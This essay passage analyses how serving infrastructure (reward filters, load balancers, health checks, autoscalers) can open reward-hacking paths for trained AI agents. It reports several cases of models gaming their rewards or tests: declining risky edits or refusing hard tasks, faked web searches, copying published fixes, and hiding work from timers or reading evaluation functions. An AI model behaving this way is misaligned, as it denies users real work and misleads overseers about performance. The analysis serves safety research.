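In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.06 to the flattering answer's score. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.04, but together they put the flattering one ahead by 0.02. Sculley and colleagues called the general difficulty "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In OpenAI's case, testing the combination didn't help. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model.

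### Update and release

Reinforcement learning of this kind works best when the model being updated also produced the examples. If a backlog builds up, or processing moves overnight to save money, the job trains on an older version's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that this raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For instance, the old data might come from a version that asked too few clarifying questions, and the job would keep rewarding questions even though the live version already asks plenty.

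Outputs can also re-enter training as examples for a model to imitate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal for it favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied that reward only when the personality was switched on, but the habit also grew in training samples without the personality, nearly as fast in relative terms. OpenAI then found many such outputs in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation, which can reinforce the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. The reused examples served much the same role as the log in an undeclared-consumer problem, whether or not the teams involved had told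 each other about them.

The last step is the decision to release. Cursor tests each new version for significant regressions, and in live A/B tests on Composer 1.5 it measured these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These are respectable gains for a product already in heavy use, although Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures are also close to what a live reward would naturally count. If the first measure is the share of edits that users keep, a model could raise it by declining risky edits, as Composer once did. It would be harder for a model to do well that way on a release test that tracked how many requests ended in a working change.

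The same weakness could appear outside Cursor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that trains on accepted and rejected code completions and releases the new model if its acceptance rate is higher. A model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only the easiest completions, so this release metric can favor overly cautious models even when the training reward does not.

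### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argues that users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't. Cursor also argues that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and that each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

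Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try out tricks to get more reward there. Training with real users removes that cue. Wider use also revealed the GPT-4o model's flattery after its release. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday. But Cursor's five-hour cycle could run about fourteen times in three days, and users in OpenAI's earlier live test had rated the flattering model well.

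The argument is conditional, and both of Composer's hacks worked where its condition failed. A user who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the filter discarded the example. A user who got an unnecessary question had no bad edit to reject. Cursor caught the second hack by monitoring the rate of edits, which its reward did not adequately protect. For the argument to hold, the user's displeasure has to reach someone through a channel that the hack doesn't also block.

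Users also can't object to behavior they don't notice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's models, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Someone reading the answer would have little reason to suspect this. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes an OpenAI passage that attributes the behavior to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 still did it about 35 times per 100,000 turns in real ChatGPT traffic.

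Williams and colleagues re-ran past conversations with a new model and had an automated auditor inspect the results. This method would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do it, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the production system, so the system around the model strongly affected the measured rate.

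Cheating in simulated training is sometimes visible too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but instead found the published fix, copied it, and passed the tests. The developers could still compare the agents' stated intentions with what they did next, and they responded by preparing the environments more carefully and auditing throughout training. This kind of inspection works with or without users. Cursor's argument holds best for failures that users notice quickly and that the pipeline records. For other failures, a live system needs auditing at least as much as a simulated one.

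### When operations staff make the change

Model developers, not operations staff, set up the rewards and filters in all these cases. No one has published counts of how often routine maintenance introduces a filter like Cursor's.

The same arithmetic applies whoever makes the edit. Suppose the shop's operations staff cap the size of stored conversations, and the logging service drops any that exceed the cap. The shop scores success at 1 and failure at 0, and its training job subtracts an average of 0.7. A conversation with a 30% chance of success is then worth −0.4 on average if the agent handles it normally, and 0 if the agent pads it past the cap. The cap has opened a path, in the previous section's sense, from conversation length to reward.

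Large training systems already mix the two kinds of work. During the Composer 2 run, Cursor could replace code in running processes without restarting the job, and training continued through partial and complete outages of the services around it. A job that continues through an outage keeps learning from the examples that still arrive, which may not be a fair sample if the tasks that fail are the long or difficult ones. Both features are good engineering, and the Composer 2 report doesn't link either to a reward hack.

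Unlike most operations staff, developers know that the data feeds a reward, and they look at the model's behaviour after a change. Someone who shortens a log's retention period may know only that the disk was full. Undoing the change also doesn't immediately undo what the agent has learned. Restoring the shop's old size limit would make padded conversations count again, but the agent would keep padding until enough bad marks had trained the habit out or someone had also restored the earlier weights.

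## Load balancing: how routing rules decide which consequences reach the agent

A load balancer chooses which replica handles a conversation before the conversation enters the reward pipeline. That choice affects how long the customer waits, whether the answer arrives and, if the replicas store their own data, what the agent finds there. Staff can often change the routing rule by editing one line of configuration.

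### How a broken replica attracts traffic

Round robin sends requests to each replica in turn, regardless of how loaded it is. Google relied on it for many years, even though some requests to many of its services use at least 1,000 times as much processor time as others. The least-outstanding-requests rule instead sends each new request to the replica with the fewest unfinished ones, and takes turns when several are tied. An overloaded replica finishes requests slowly, so they pile up and new ones go elsewhere. Health-checked routing adds a regular test, such as a short request that should get an immediate reply, and sends nothing to a replica that fails it.

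The least-outstanding rule treats finishing quickly as a sign of spare capacity. A broken replica can also finish quickly, because returning an error usually takes much less work than answering. Suppose nine working replicas take 100 milliseconds per request, while a tenth fails every request in 5 milliseconds. If the load balancer keeps one request open at each replica at all times, each working replica completes 10 requests per second and the broken one gets through 200. The broken replica's share is

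200 ÷ (9 × 10 + 200) = 200 ÷ 290 ≈ 69%

Before it broke, it received 10%. Google's engineers, who write that they learned about this pitfall "the hard way", call it sinkholing.

The calculation assumes that another request is always waiting. In quiet periods, most replicas have no open requests, so the load balancer rotates among them and the broken one gets little more than a tenth of the requests. A service is therefore more exposed to this problem when it runs close to capacity, as the shop does after raising its autoscaler's target.

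Google's remedy is to count recent errors as if they were still open requests. Amazon's is to delay error responses until they take as long as the average success, according to Lumigo's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus 6*, a summary of Amazon's engineering articles. The two remedies have different effects in the example:

| Treatment of errors | Requests per second to the broken replica | Its share |
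|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 69% |
| Delay each error to 100 milliseconds | 10 | 10% |
| Count each error as open for one more second | About 1 | About 1% |

Google also describes a weighted form of round robin, in which replicas report their processor use, request rate and error rate. A replica gets more work if it completes many requests for the processor time it uses, and less if it returns errors. Like the other two remedies, this one works only if the system can distinguish errors from successful responses.

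### When a model version refuses quickly

Software that routes requests among language models uses many of the same measures. LiteLLM forwards requests to models from many suppliers, and its *Router* documentation describes options for choosing the deployment, or running model, with the lowest response time or the fewest ongoing calls. Deployments that share a name can run different models. In one example, GPT-4 and a small Llama model are both listed under the name of a third model, and the program picks the cheaper one. OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization* explains that the service, which passes requests to many model providers, also routes on live measurements of response times, error rates and availability.

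Suppose the shop runs two versions of its agent behind a least-outstanding-requests router. One version works at hard tasks, and the other politely declines them. The figures are invented:

| | Persistent version | Refusing version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks (half of the total) | 2 seconds, 90% solved | 2 seconds, 90% solved |
| Hard tasks (the other half) | 10 seconds, 50% solved | 0.5 seconds, none solved |
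| Average time | 6 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Average solved | 70% | 45% |
| Share of traffic when busy | 17% | 83% |

The shop solves about 49% of tasks with this router, but would solve 57.5% with an even split. Counting errors doesn't help, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" reaches the load balancer as a normal, successful response. A rule that always picked the lowest average response time would send almost everything to the refusing version. LiteLLM lets operators spread requests over deployments within a chosen margin of the fastest, such as 50%, but the persistent version is far too slow to fall within that margin.

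Error rules can widen the gap between versions. If the router has a 30-second limit, a version that spends 31 seconds on a difficult request returns an error, while a version that refuses the request does not. Under LiteLLM's default settings, one failed call takes a deployment out of use for 60 seconds.

Extra traffic becomes part of a path to reward if the company keeps the version that handles the most requests, or if the score includes speed or error rate. Training the next model to imitate a random sample of the logs creates a similar pressure, since 83% of the examples would come from the refusing version. The next model would then refuse more, finish sooner and supply even more of the logs. The evidence for this is an ordinary server failure plus arithmetic, and it includes no case of a deployed model learning to refuse quickly because doing so brought it more traffic.

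Some routers learn their own rules, which depend on what their designers count as a good result. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) treats routing as a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options and discovers their value by trying them. Its router optimizes only for response quality and gets feedback on only a small fraction of prompts. The router in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) learns from users' preferences between two responses, but its target also includes a model score based on performance, cost, latency and other factors. A quick refusal gains nothing from its speed under the first target, but it gains under the second if latency and cost are weighted heavily enough to outweigh the user's dissatisfaction.

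*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a provider that saves money when impatient users abandon slow tasks, but risks losing them as subscribers. In some conditions, the provider does better by deliberately slowing its responses, which leaves users worse off. The incentive in this model is the company's, but a router trained to cut costs could acquire it without anyone choosing the policy. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't show that this has happened with any router.

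### Health checks that remove working servers

A health check can also make the opposite mistake and take working machines out of service. This happened on a large scale on October 20, 2025, during an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The outage involved no learning agent.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to the night before, when a fault in automated address management left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, without a working address in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new servers had fallen far behind. When launches resumed at about 5:30 in the morning, the network settings that the new servers needed to communicate arrived late.

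AWS's Network Load Balancer relies on a separate health-checking system, which brought new servers into service before they had received all their network settings. Some checks then failed even though the load balancer's machines and the customers' servers behind them were healthy. Each failure removed a machine from the list of addresses that receive traffic, and the next successful check put it back.

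This alternation increased the load on the health-checking system until its checks ran late. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which removes an entire availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region) from the address list. Load balancers that spanned several zones lost capacity, and applications had connection errors when the remaining capacity was too small. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the increased errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the server-launch system had recovered.

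AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. LiteLLM has a blunter safeguard. If every deployment fails its check, the router ignores the checks and keeps sending requests, according to LiteLLM's *Health Check Routing*. Operators can also have LiteLLM count failed checks and failed customer requests together, and the router drops any deployment that exceeds the allowed number. How a model handles real requests then helps determine whether it stays in service.

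This could open a path in the shop if the agent's work can delay a health check. Suppose that a replica busy with a very long task responds late, and the load balancer removes it. The customer's connection drops, and the customer gives up. As with the slow answers, the scoring service may then count the conversation as solved:

long task → late health check → replica removed → customer leaves → score

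The AWS outage is evidence for only the middle step of this chain, in which a health check removes a working machine. Whether an agent's task can delay the check depends on how the team built its replicas. Engineers can test this by giving one replica a long task and watching whether it still answers its health checks on time.

### Session affinity and hidden incentives

Session affinity is a routing rule that keeps sending the same user or task to the same replica. Staff often turn it on for speed, because a replica can reuse work it has already done on a conversation. The rule also makes the agent much more likely to encounter the results of its own earlier actions.

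Suppose each of the shop's N replicas keeps its own notes, and the load balancer assigns every message to a replica at random. If the agent leaves a note while handling a customer's first message, the second message has a 1/N chance of reaching the same replica, or 10% with ten replicas. With affinity, the second message almost always reaches the same replica, unless that replica has failed or the autoscaler has removed it.

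Suppose that leaving a misleading note lowers the agent's score by 0.05 but raises the score of any later message on that replica by 0.20. Each customer writes twice, and the training job credits each customer's case only with that case's score.

| Routing | Chance of meeting the note | Expected gain in the same case | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten replicas | 10% | 0.02 | −0.03 |
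| Affinity | Nearly 100% | 0.20 | +0.15 |

The note also raises the scores of other customers' cases, so in the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is present under both routing rules. Random routing hides it from the training job, much as context swapping did in their unit tests, because most of the benefit goes to cases that did not bear the burden of writing the note. Turning affinity on would reveal the incentive without changing the model or the scoring rule. This is an inference from their experiments on very small learners, and they did not study load balancers.

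Random routing is also weaker protection than context swapping. Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through the copies in a fixed order, so a learner could not return to a copy until it had visited all the others, whereas under random routing it can return at any time. If the shop's customer sends three further messages instead of one, the agent meets its note 0.3 times on average and gains 0.06, which is more than it loses by leaving the note. With one further message but only three replicas, the expected gain is about 0.067, which also exceeds that loss.

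Context swapping also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which is false when replicas share a cache or a database. Random routing doesn't hide the incentive when a live test gives each version its own replicas, because the test counts the benefit to all of a version's cases, including those of customers who arrive after the note is written.

A real incident at Anthropic involved both a load-balancing change and this kind of persistent routing, which Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, calls "sticky". On August 5, 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. A load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the rate reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code,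 Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Affinity changes who is affected by a fault like this. At a rate of 16%, random routing would misroute at least one message in about 83% of ten-message conversations, but rarely more than a few messages in any one conversation. Under perfect affinity, 16% of conversations would go entirely to the wrong servers and the rest would be unaffected. If those conversations were later scored for training, the reward would partly measure which servers the customer had been assigned to.

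InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes two other faults that lowered answer quality in the same weeks, which made users' reports hard to interpret. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The incident is good evidence that a load-balancing change can spread an existing fault to many more requests. The routing bug was more than three weeks old when the load-balancing change was made, and Anthropic deployed the first fixes between September 2 and 4, within a week of the change. This was a fault in serving, not a case of a model exploiting its routing.

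### Live tests that share their logs

When the load balancer splits customers between two versions for a live test, the comparison assumes that a customer's result depends only on the version that served them. If both versions keep learning from the same logs, the result also depends on what the other version has done.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They examined a test on a large commercial recommender that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms. The new algorithm promoted recently published content more heavily. People in countries that kept the old algorithm also engaged more with recent content, and the increase was larger where tastes were more similar to those in countries using the new one. The likely explanation is that the new algorithm gathered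 data on which recent items people liked, and the old one learned from it. Brennan and colleagues caution that their before-and-after comparison does not rigorously prove this mechanism.

In a simulation of 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, researchers could calculate how each algorithm would have done on its own. In the worst cases, sharing data made an algorithm's success rate look almost ten times as high as it would have been alone.

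An exaggerated result might still identify the better version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) found that whether it identifies the wrong one depends on exploration, which means trying options that look worse to learn about them. Suppose the shop's agent can use an old style of reply that solves 50% of cases or a new one that solves 60%. A greedy version always uses whichever style has done better so far. An exploring version does the same in 90% of cases and picks a style at random in the rest. When the greedy version works alone, a third of the time it has bad luck with its first few new-style replies and never tries that style again.

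| Version | Cases solved alone | Cases solved with shared logs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 56.7% | 60% |
| Exploring | 59.5% | 59.5% |

These figures are invented, but Li and colleagues prove the general pattern for several standard algorithms. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to time. When it shares data with an exploring algorithm, its expected loss stays below a fixed limit. It learns from the other algorithm's experiments without incurring the losses they cause, so the test favours the version that would do worse by itself. The test still picks the right winner if the weaker version's fault is that it explores too much.

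Most of this research concerns recommenders, so applying it to language-model agents is an inference. The same mechanism could hide an exploit. Suppose one version learns that padding conversations helps it avoid a bad mark, as in the shop's logging example. If a shared training job spreads the habit to both versions, both scores rise and the test shows no difference. An operator who compares only the two groups would miss the exploit, but also comparing them with last month's scores might reveal it.

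Companies have practical reasons to share logs. Li and colleagues point out that separate logs give each algorithm less data and require engineers to maintain two sets of counts and models. A storage clean-up that merged two log tables could turn an isolated test into a shared one, and the team running the test might not hear of it.

Brennan and colleagues simulated three designs to reduce the leak. One trains each algorithm only on its own users' data, another assigns each group of similar users to a single algorithm, and the third divides both the users and the items between the algorithms. All three reduced the average error, but training on separate data can introduce a new error, because having less data may hurt one algorithm more than the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data and weighting each example so that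 each algorithm trains on roughly the mix it would have produced itself. Calculating the weights requires good estimates of how likely each algorithm was to produce each example.

Li and colleagues offer a simpler check that fits the way companies already release software. The operator gradually sends more customers to the apparent winner and watches the average score across both groups. If the average falls as the winner's share grows, the winner was probably relying on the other version's exploration. But the check depends on the score being sound. If the winner is ahead because it has found an exploit, the average will rise with its share, and the check will not detect the problem.

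## Autoscaling: when the agent's own load changes the resources it is scored on

A load balancer divides requests among replicas, and an autoscaler sets the number of replicas based on measured load. The agent creates some of that load. An agent that looks up an order three times instead of once, or resends a request after a slow response, adds to the load and may end up running on more machines.

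Suppose ten replicas are running at 80% of their processor allowance and the target is 50%. The scaling rule then gives:

10 × 80 ÷ 50 = 16

Kubernetes adds the six replicas without waiting to check whether the load lasts. By default, it can double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more, every 15 seconds. It waits five minutes before removing them.

### From extra calls to a higher score

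Suppose the shop sets its target at 50% and adds a bonus for quick replies to the agent's score. The company pays for the replicas, but their cost is not part of the score. This creates a possible path:

extra calls → measured load → more replicas → faster replies → score

Adding replicas doesn't make replies faster than before if the extra work that triggered the increase continues. In the simplest queueing model, a reply that needs 5 seconds of work takes 5 ÷ (1 − u) seconds including the wait, where u is the fraction of time the replica is busy. At 50% that is 10 seconds. If the agent creates 60% more work, the replicas are busy 80% of the time and replies take 25 seconds until the autoscaler reacts. The autoscaler then increases the number of replicas from ten to sixteen, at the company's expense. Because the extra work continues, each replica is again busy half the time and replies again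 take 10 seconds, so the agent gains nothing.

A larger pool handles random bunches of messages slightly better. If all the replicas draw from one queue, the chance that a message has to wait falls from 3.6% with ten replicas to 0.9% with sixteen. At this load, that saves only about 0.03 seconds per reply.

A short burst of extra calls can reduce reply times more than a constant extra load. If the agent stops making the extra calls once the new replicas are running, sixteen replicas share the work normally done by ten, each is busy 31% of the time, and replies take about 7.3 seconds. The autoscaler keeps the spare replicas for five minutes. With a 30-second burst, the average reply time over the period is roughly 8.9 seconds instead of 10. If the burst has to last longer than about 55 seconds, the slow replies at the start outweigh the fast ones later. A replica that needs several minutes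 to load a large model would also use up most of the five minutes before it could help.

### Changes that open or close the path

The choice of metric matters more. Suppose staff switch the autoscaler from processor use to calls per second, because call counts rise sooner in a surge. A repeated order lookup now counts as much as a long answer, although it uses almost no processor time. If the agent makes 60% more calls by adding such lookups, the autoscaler again provides sixteen replicas, although the amount of work has hardly changed.

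| Agent's behaviour | Autoscaler measures | Replicas | Processor use | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Either | 10 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| Constant extra work | Processor use | 16 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| Constant cheap calls | Calls per second | 16 | 31% | 7.3 seconds |
| Constant cheap calls, limit of ten replicas | Calls per second | 10 | 50% | 10 seconds |

The gain now lasts as long as the agent keeps making calls that need little processing. Keeping processor use as a second metric wouldn't prevent this, because Kubernetes calculates a replica count for each metric and uses the largest. A limit of ten replicas does prevent it, but someone who later raises that limit to prepare for a holiday sale would open the path.

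The gain is harder for training to detect when more conversations share the replicas. If 200 are open, one that doubles its calls raises the total by 0.5%, too little to move an autoscaler that ignores deviations of less than 10%. The nightly training job credits each conversation only with its own score, so it has almost nothing to reinforce. The incentive still exists, but it is what Krueger and colleagues call hidden.

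Suppose a live test compares two versions of an agent that share one pool of replicas, and one version makes extra calls. Those calls cause the autoscaler to add replicas, which speeds up replies for both versions, so the test shows no difference in speed. If staff then give each version its own pool to track costs separately, only the version that makes extra calls gets the faster replies, and it may win. Including each pool's cost in the comparison would remove this advantage, provided the additional replicas cost more than the faster replies are worth.

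These figures are invented, but experiments have tested parts of the path. *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how automatic retries affect autoscaling. One used Bookinfo, a small demonstration website, on Kubernetes with its default autoscaler. Traffic surged, one service scaled up more slowly than the service calling it, and the caller retried each failed request up to five times. The slow service peaked at 616 replicas. With retries turned off, it peaked at about a third of that number under the same surge.

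Retries can therefore triple the number of replicas, but without them this site's responses took up to 30% less time and the share of rejected requests fell from 5% to 4%. In a test on Amazon's cloud, a program calling a database also became up to 2,000% slower during nearly 20 minutes of retries. The database then settled at a capacity of 448 operations per second when it needed 383, and Amazon's slow scale-down rules can keep such an excess in place for hours or days. Any benefit from the spare capacity would go mostly to later requests, which again makes it hard for training to credit the retries.

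ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises evidence that computing resources affect agents' scores on a coding benchmark. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allocations, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest. Increasing resources up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, agents solved problems they had previously failed. Anthropic set the allocations, so the result doesn't show an agent obtaining more resources for itself.

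### Why delay makes a stable loop swing

An autoscaler also affects the load it measures, and this loop can become unstable. Let x be the number of replicas the service is short of, with a negative number meaning that it has too many. At each step, the autoscaler corrects a fraction k of the shortage:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t) = (1 − k) x(t)

The shortage shrinks whenever 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. When k is between 1 and 2, the loop overshoots, but by less each time.

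Now suppose the autoscaler acts on a reading that is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1)

Trying a solution of the form x(t) = r^t gives r² − r + k = 0. When k is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so x swings back and forth and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The loop now settles only for k between 0 and 1. At k = 1.2, starting from a steady shortage of ten replicas, the two versions behave like this:

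| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading one step old | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

Staff can unintentionally introduce a delay like this by lengthening the measuring window, which smooths the reading but includes older data in the average. If the autoscaler acts on the average of the last n readings, the loop settles only for k below n(1 − cos(π/n)). The limit is 1.5 for three readings and about 1.17 for four. At k = 1.2, lengthening the window from three readings to four makes a stable loop swing more and more widely.

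The Kubernetes rule is designed to correct the whole error at once, which corresponds to k = 1 if the error is measured as a ratio. If the reading is one step old, the rule alone would put the loop exactly on the border, where the number of replicas rises and falls in a six-step cycle forever. The 10% tolerance and the five-minute wait before scaling down are meant to damp such swings. Agents can amplify the swings by resending requests when replies are slow. If the resent requests make a shortage of ten replicas look like a shortage of twelve, k rises from 1 to 1.2.

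*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports a comparable effect in a simulator. A simple autoscaler reacted whenever load crossed a threshold. When its readings were 10 seconds old, it swung between its minimum and maximum number of replicas, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. It performed competitively with delays of 2 seconds or less. A controller built to the Kubernetes specification, including the tolerance and the five-minute wait, stayed within a narrow range under the same 10-second delay.

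### Stable components that destabilise one another

In the delay model, one controller has trouble with its own readings. Larger systems have many controllers, and even if each works well alone, the corrections of one can disturb another. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such interactions can lead to a metastable failure, a bad state that a system keeps itself in after the disturbance that caused it has gone. The paper traces this failure to a metastable fault, a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to recover can push the next one further from its goal.

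To make this exact, Farahbakhsh and colleagues give each component a number that measures its distance from a good state, where the number is zero. The component's own actions never increase it. For a server, it might be the number of waiting requests beyond what the server can handle in one step. A fault exists if every component in some cycle can raise the next one's number or keep it from falling. They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure can't occur without such a fault. A system can have a fault and never fail, though, so the test, like the causal criterion for incentives, can rule out a metastable failure but can't predict one. Whether a fault leads to failure depends on timing, such as which requests a server handles first.

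The main example is a retry storm. In the simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, and a client program resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. A short surge causes a brief delay, but after a longer one, the number of unanswered requests grows without limit even though new requests have returned to 30 per step. This happens because once more than 140 requests (4 × 35) are waiting, every new request waits longer than four steps and is sent again. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step and spends much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

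The server and the client program are both working as intended. Adding servers can clear the backlog, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues show that changing the order of work is enough. The server can handle original requests before retries, or the client program can wait longer after each failed attempt.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) calculate when such a system gets stuck and how long it takes to recover. They describe the system by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried, and assign a probability to each possible change. In their example, a server that can handle 10 requests per second receives 9.5, and clients wait 9 seconds before retrying, up to three times. The load rises to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but the queue still has not emptied ten minutes later.

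Without retries, the same server always recovers, because its load of 9.5 requests per second is below its capacity of 10. With retries, recovery depends on settings that operations staff routinely change. The risk of not recovering appeared once the queue had room for more than about 90 requests, the number the server can handle before the first client gives up. An engineer who enlarges the queue so that the server rejects fewer requests could therefore introduce this risk. Shortening the clients' timeout can do the same. Cutting the load to 8 requests per second brought a quick recovery.

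A metastable failure can look like oscillation rather than overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use an internal report to describe an incident at a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. Servers sent it regular signals called heartbeats, and when a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager put these working servers to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake, so the load on the remaining servers rose and they missed heartbeats too. By the time the replacements woke, they were overloaded as well. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered, much as AWS's health checks kept removing and restoring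 healthy machines in the outage described earlier.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command for longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the heartbeat timeout. They proved that, in a model of the system, this manager always recovers, even if its designers don't know that busy servers miss heartbeats. By the same reasoning, a change that made servers slower to wake, such as a larger software image, could bring the oscillation back unless someone lengthened the delay.

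The closest result to the shop's situation involves servers that run AI agents. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, compared pairs of 90-minute runs with the same simulated agent sessions, adding five minutes of extra sessions to one run in each pair. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst became slow and stayed slow until the end. In two pairs both runs did, and in one pair neither did. A typical slow server completed less than half as many requests as the healthy server in its pair, and it ended with more than 100 open sessions, compared with fewer than ten on the healthy server.

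Agents sustain this state because each session waits for one response before making its next call. On average,

open sessions = new sessions per second × calls per session × (pause + response time)

so slower responses mean more open sessions. Each session needs some of the server's memory to avoid reprocessing its whole conversation at every call. Once the sessions no longer fit, the server has to redo that work, which took about 2 seconds per call in the middle of a session instead of 0.15, and responses slow down further. An agent that makes more calls per task raises the number of open sessions directly.

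Even without a burst of extra sessions, emptying the memory and interrupting running requests left one of five runs permanently slow. A restart or a weight update does both, and the shop updates every replica each night when it loads the new model. Limiting new sessions rescued only 2 of 8 collapsed runs, whereas pausing some of the open sessions rescued every run within six minutes.

These systems show that changing a timeout, a queue limit or a startup time can create a loop between components that each pass their own tests, and that load from clients or agents can keep the loop going. None of them contains a learner seeking reward, so they don't show that an agent would learn to start such a loop. A lasting slowdown would usually lower a score that rewards speed. It could raise the shop's original score, which counts a case as solved when the customer gives up, but that is an inference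 from two separate bodies of evidence.

Staff might also struggle to recognise such a loop from its symptoms. *SREGym* (2026), a test for AI agents that do operations work, includes metastable failures in which a trigger combines with a configuration limit that produces no errors. The agents usually found the trigger but never identified how it interacted with the limit. They still sometimes fixed the problem by correcting the trigger and restarting the affected services.

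### The search for a real case

There appears to be no documented case of an agent raising its reward by manipulating an autoscaler, or of a learned autoscaler gaming its own score. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because it has had few opportunities to happen. Khilji and colleagues report that autoscalers trained by reinforcement learning are not in production use at scale, despite more than a decade of research. Agents that run on ordinary autoscalers are common, but this path matters only if they are trained or selected on speed.

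Research prototypes show how a scaling score can hide drawbacks. Khilji and colleagues tested a learned autoscaler, published by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini in 2019, that gave a weight of 0.90 to meeting performance targets, 0.09 to limiting resource costs and only 0.01 to avoiding configuration changes. It made about 1,500 changes in each test period, while a simple threshold controller made 56, but this 27-fold difference barely affected the single score. This was a poorly chosen weight rather than an exploit, because the controller was following the weights its designers had set.

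*Learning to Remember* (2026) describes another design, which rewards the autoscaler partly for keeping processor use close to a target that the autoscaler sets itself. The designers chose this deliberately to keep the target and the score consistent. In principle, the autoscaler could earn that part of the reward by setting the target to match current use. Its gain would be limited because meeting response-time goals affects the total reward more. *SAIR* (2026) uses a language model as the autoscaler and shows it examples of its own past successes, scored on both delay and cost. Because the score includes cost, adding replicas just to speed up responses is less attractive than it would be for the shop's agent.

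The nearest documented exploits target the measurement of performance and don't involve creating load to obtain more machines. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster GPU programs, with speed as the reward. The benchmark timed only the main sequence of operations, and the model learned to move work into parallel sequences that the timer didn't cover. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task. Some of them searched the running software for the evaluation functions, used these to test several candidate answers and submitted the best. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while genuine solutions reached about 0.01.

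## Caches and other shared storage

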